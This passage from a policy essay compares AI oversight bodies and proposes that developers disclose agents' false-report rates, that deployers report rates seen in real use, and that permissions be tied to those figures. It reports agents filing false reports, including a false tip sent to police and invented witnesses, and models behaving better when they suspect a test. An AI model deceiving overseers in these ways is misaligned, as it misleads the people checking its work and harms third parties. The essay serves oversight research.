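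A developer with a right to redact can still withhold a great deal of evidence. METR had about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. That study was about the speed of AI development, where the evidence includes commercial secrets, so redactions might be lighter in a study of deception. METR did at least tell readers how much was missing, so they could treat its conclusions with appropriate caution.

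Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

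The point about revocable access is the most serious. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it used free tokens, so Anthropic has little financial influence over it. But an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its reports. A law guaranteeing access would solve this better than a promise from the developer. Social ties matter less when an evaluator reports a count that others can check, such as the number of false lists in 3,000 trials, than when it judges whether a model is safe.

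### How these bodies compare with the consortia

| Body | Access to models | Authority | Speed | Openness | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security consortia | Mostly that of ordinary customers | None, unless a contract or law adopts the text | SAFE's draft came a week after the Alliance launched | Usually high, with public drafts | Developers and vendors help write and fund the work |
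| US agencies | Largely what developers agree to give | Voluntary so far | Practices came three months after the July incidents | Final text is public | Nothing to sell, but under an administration that prefers cooperation |
| California and the EU | Reports from developers | Fines | Slow to write and amend | Rules are public, but most reports to officials aren't | High, though developers commented on drafts |
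| Developers | Full | Over their own models | Fast when they choose to be | They decide what to publish | None when judging themselves |
| Outside evaluators | Deep, but developers can withdraw it | None | Weeks or months | Reports are public, with redactions | Partial |

No body in the table has both full access and the power to impose requirements on everyone. The consortia do best on openness, and their drafts can advance quickly, but they have little access and no authority. That supports dividing the work, as long as those doing it share information. At present, a developer can measure how often its model gives false reports, and an operator can set the agent's permissions, without either seeing the other's work.

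### What a working handover would contain

A handover would start with a list of responsibilities. For each risk in its guidance, a consortium would name who deals with it and cite the exact clause in that party's document, or mark the risk as uncovered if no such clause exists. The list would have exposed the problem in the OpenID Foundation's response, because a clause on scheming would have been hard to find in a publication about attacks. MOSAIC could keep the list, since its members include both NIST and the main consortia.

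The developer would then supply a short record with every model release. It should contain:

- the rate of false reports in a published test, with the number of trials and every failure
- the harness, safeguards and permissions used in the test
- the difference in results when the model was told that it was being tested
- situations that made false reports more common, such as targets the agent couldn't reach
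- the name of any outside evaluator who checked the figures, and a statement of what the developer redacted

The consortium's part would be a rule that turns this record into limits on what the agent may do. Suppose a company already compares its agent's reports with a log. The number of false reports that it misses each month is roughly:

missed reports = tasks per month × rate of false reports × share of false reports that the check misses

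Suppose an agent does 200 tasks a day, or 6,000 in a 30-day month, and the company's check misses 5% of its false reports. A consortium might rule that an agent may delete files without approval only if the company expects to miss fewer than one false report a month. The developer would then have to show that the agent files false reports on fewer than 1 in 300 tasks, or about 0.33%. At exactly 1 in 300, the agent would file 20 false reports a month, and the check would miss one on average.

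A model with an upper bound of 0.1% would meet this rule, because the company would miss at most about 0.3 false reports a month. But if the upper bound rose to 2.5% because the model suspected a test in most of the trials and made them uninformative, the company could miss up to 7.5 a month. It would then have to require approval for deletions, run fewer tasks or improve its check. The 5% figure comes from reports that an auditor planted, so the consortium should leave a generous margin for subtler falsehoods.

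The rule should also treat good and bad results differently. A high rate of false reports is a strong reason to tighten an agent's permissions, but a low rate is a weaker reason to loosen them, because an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test. Some safeguards should therefore stay in place whatever the results, such as backups that the agent can't delete and a log that it can't edit. Beyond those safeguards, good results could justify giving the agent more freedom.

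Developers would also have to warn customers about problems they find later. According to Hoefer, Anthropic took about two months to detect that its agent had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip, and the police criticised the delay. A customer whose agent runs on the same model would want to know within days, in time to restrict the agent and review its recent reports. The notice could be as brief as "this version sometimes invents a witness when a form requires one", and the consortium's rule would specify which permissions to suspend.

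Deployers should also send information to developers. A company that compares an agent's reports with its logs sees how the agent behaves in real work, where it may be less likely to suspect a test. Each month the company could send the developer the model version, the number of tasks and the number of false reports, without revealing what the files contained. If a thousand companies did this, the developer could compare the rate of false reports in use with the rate in its tests, and anyone certifying an agent's honesty would need that comparison. Companies would have to send their figures even when they found no false reports, because the developer needs the total number of tasks to calculate the rate.

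Developers might refuse because the record could embarrass them or help someone sue, and because a developer that published alone would look worse than rivals that published nothing. Large customers could require the record in their contracts. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and a regulator could reasonably interpret that to include rates of false reports. The six companies in the White House accord could also agree to use the same record in the standards due by 31 January, which would remove the disadvantage of publishing alone.

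This arrangement wouldn't cover every model. A company can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it without contacting the original developer, whose test results may no longer apply. The company would then have to run the test itself or accept the strictest permissions for the agent. Those permissions should also apply whenever a developer doesn't supply a record. Otherwise, each side might assume that the other has checked the agent.
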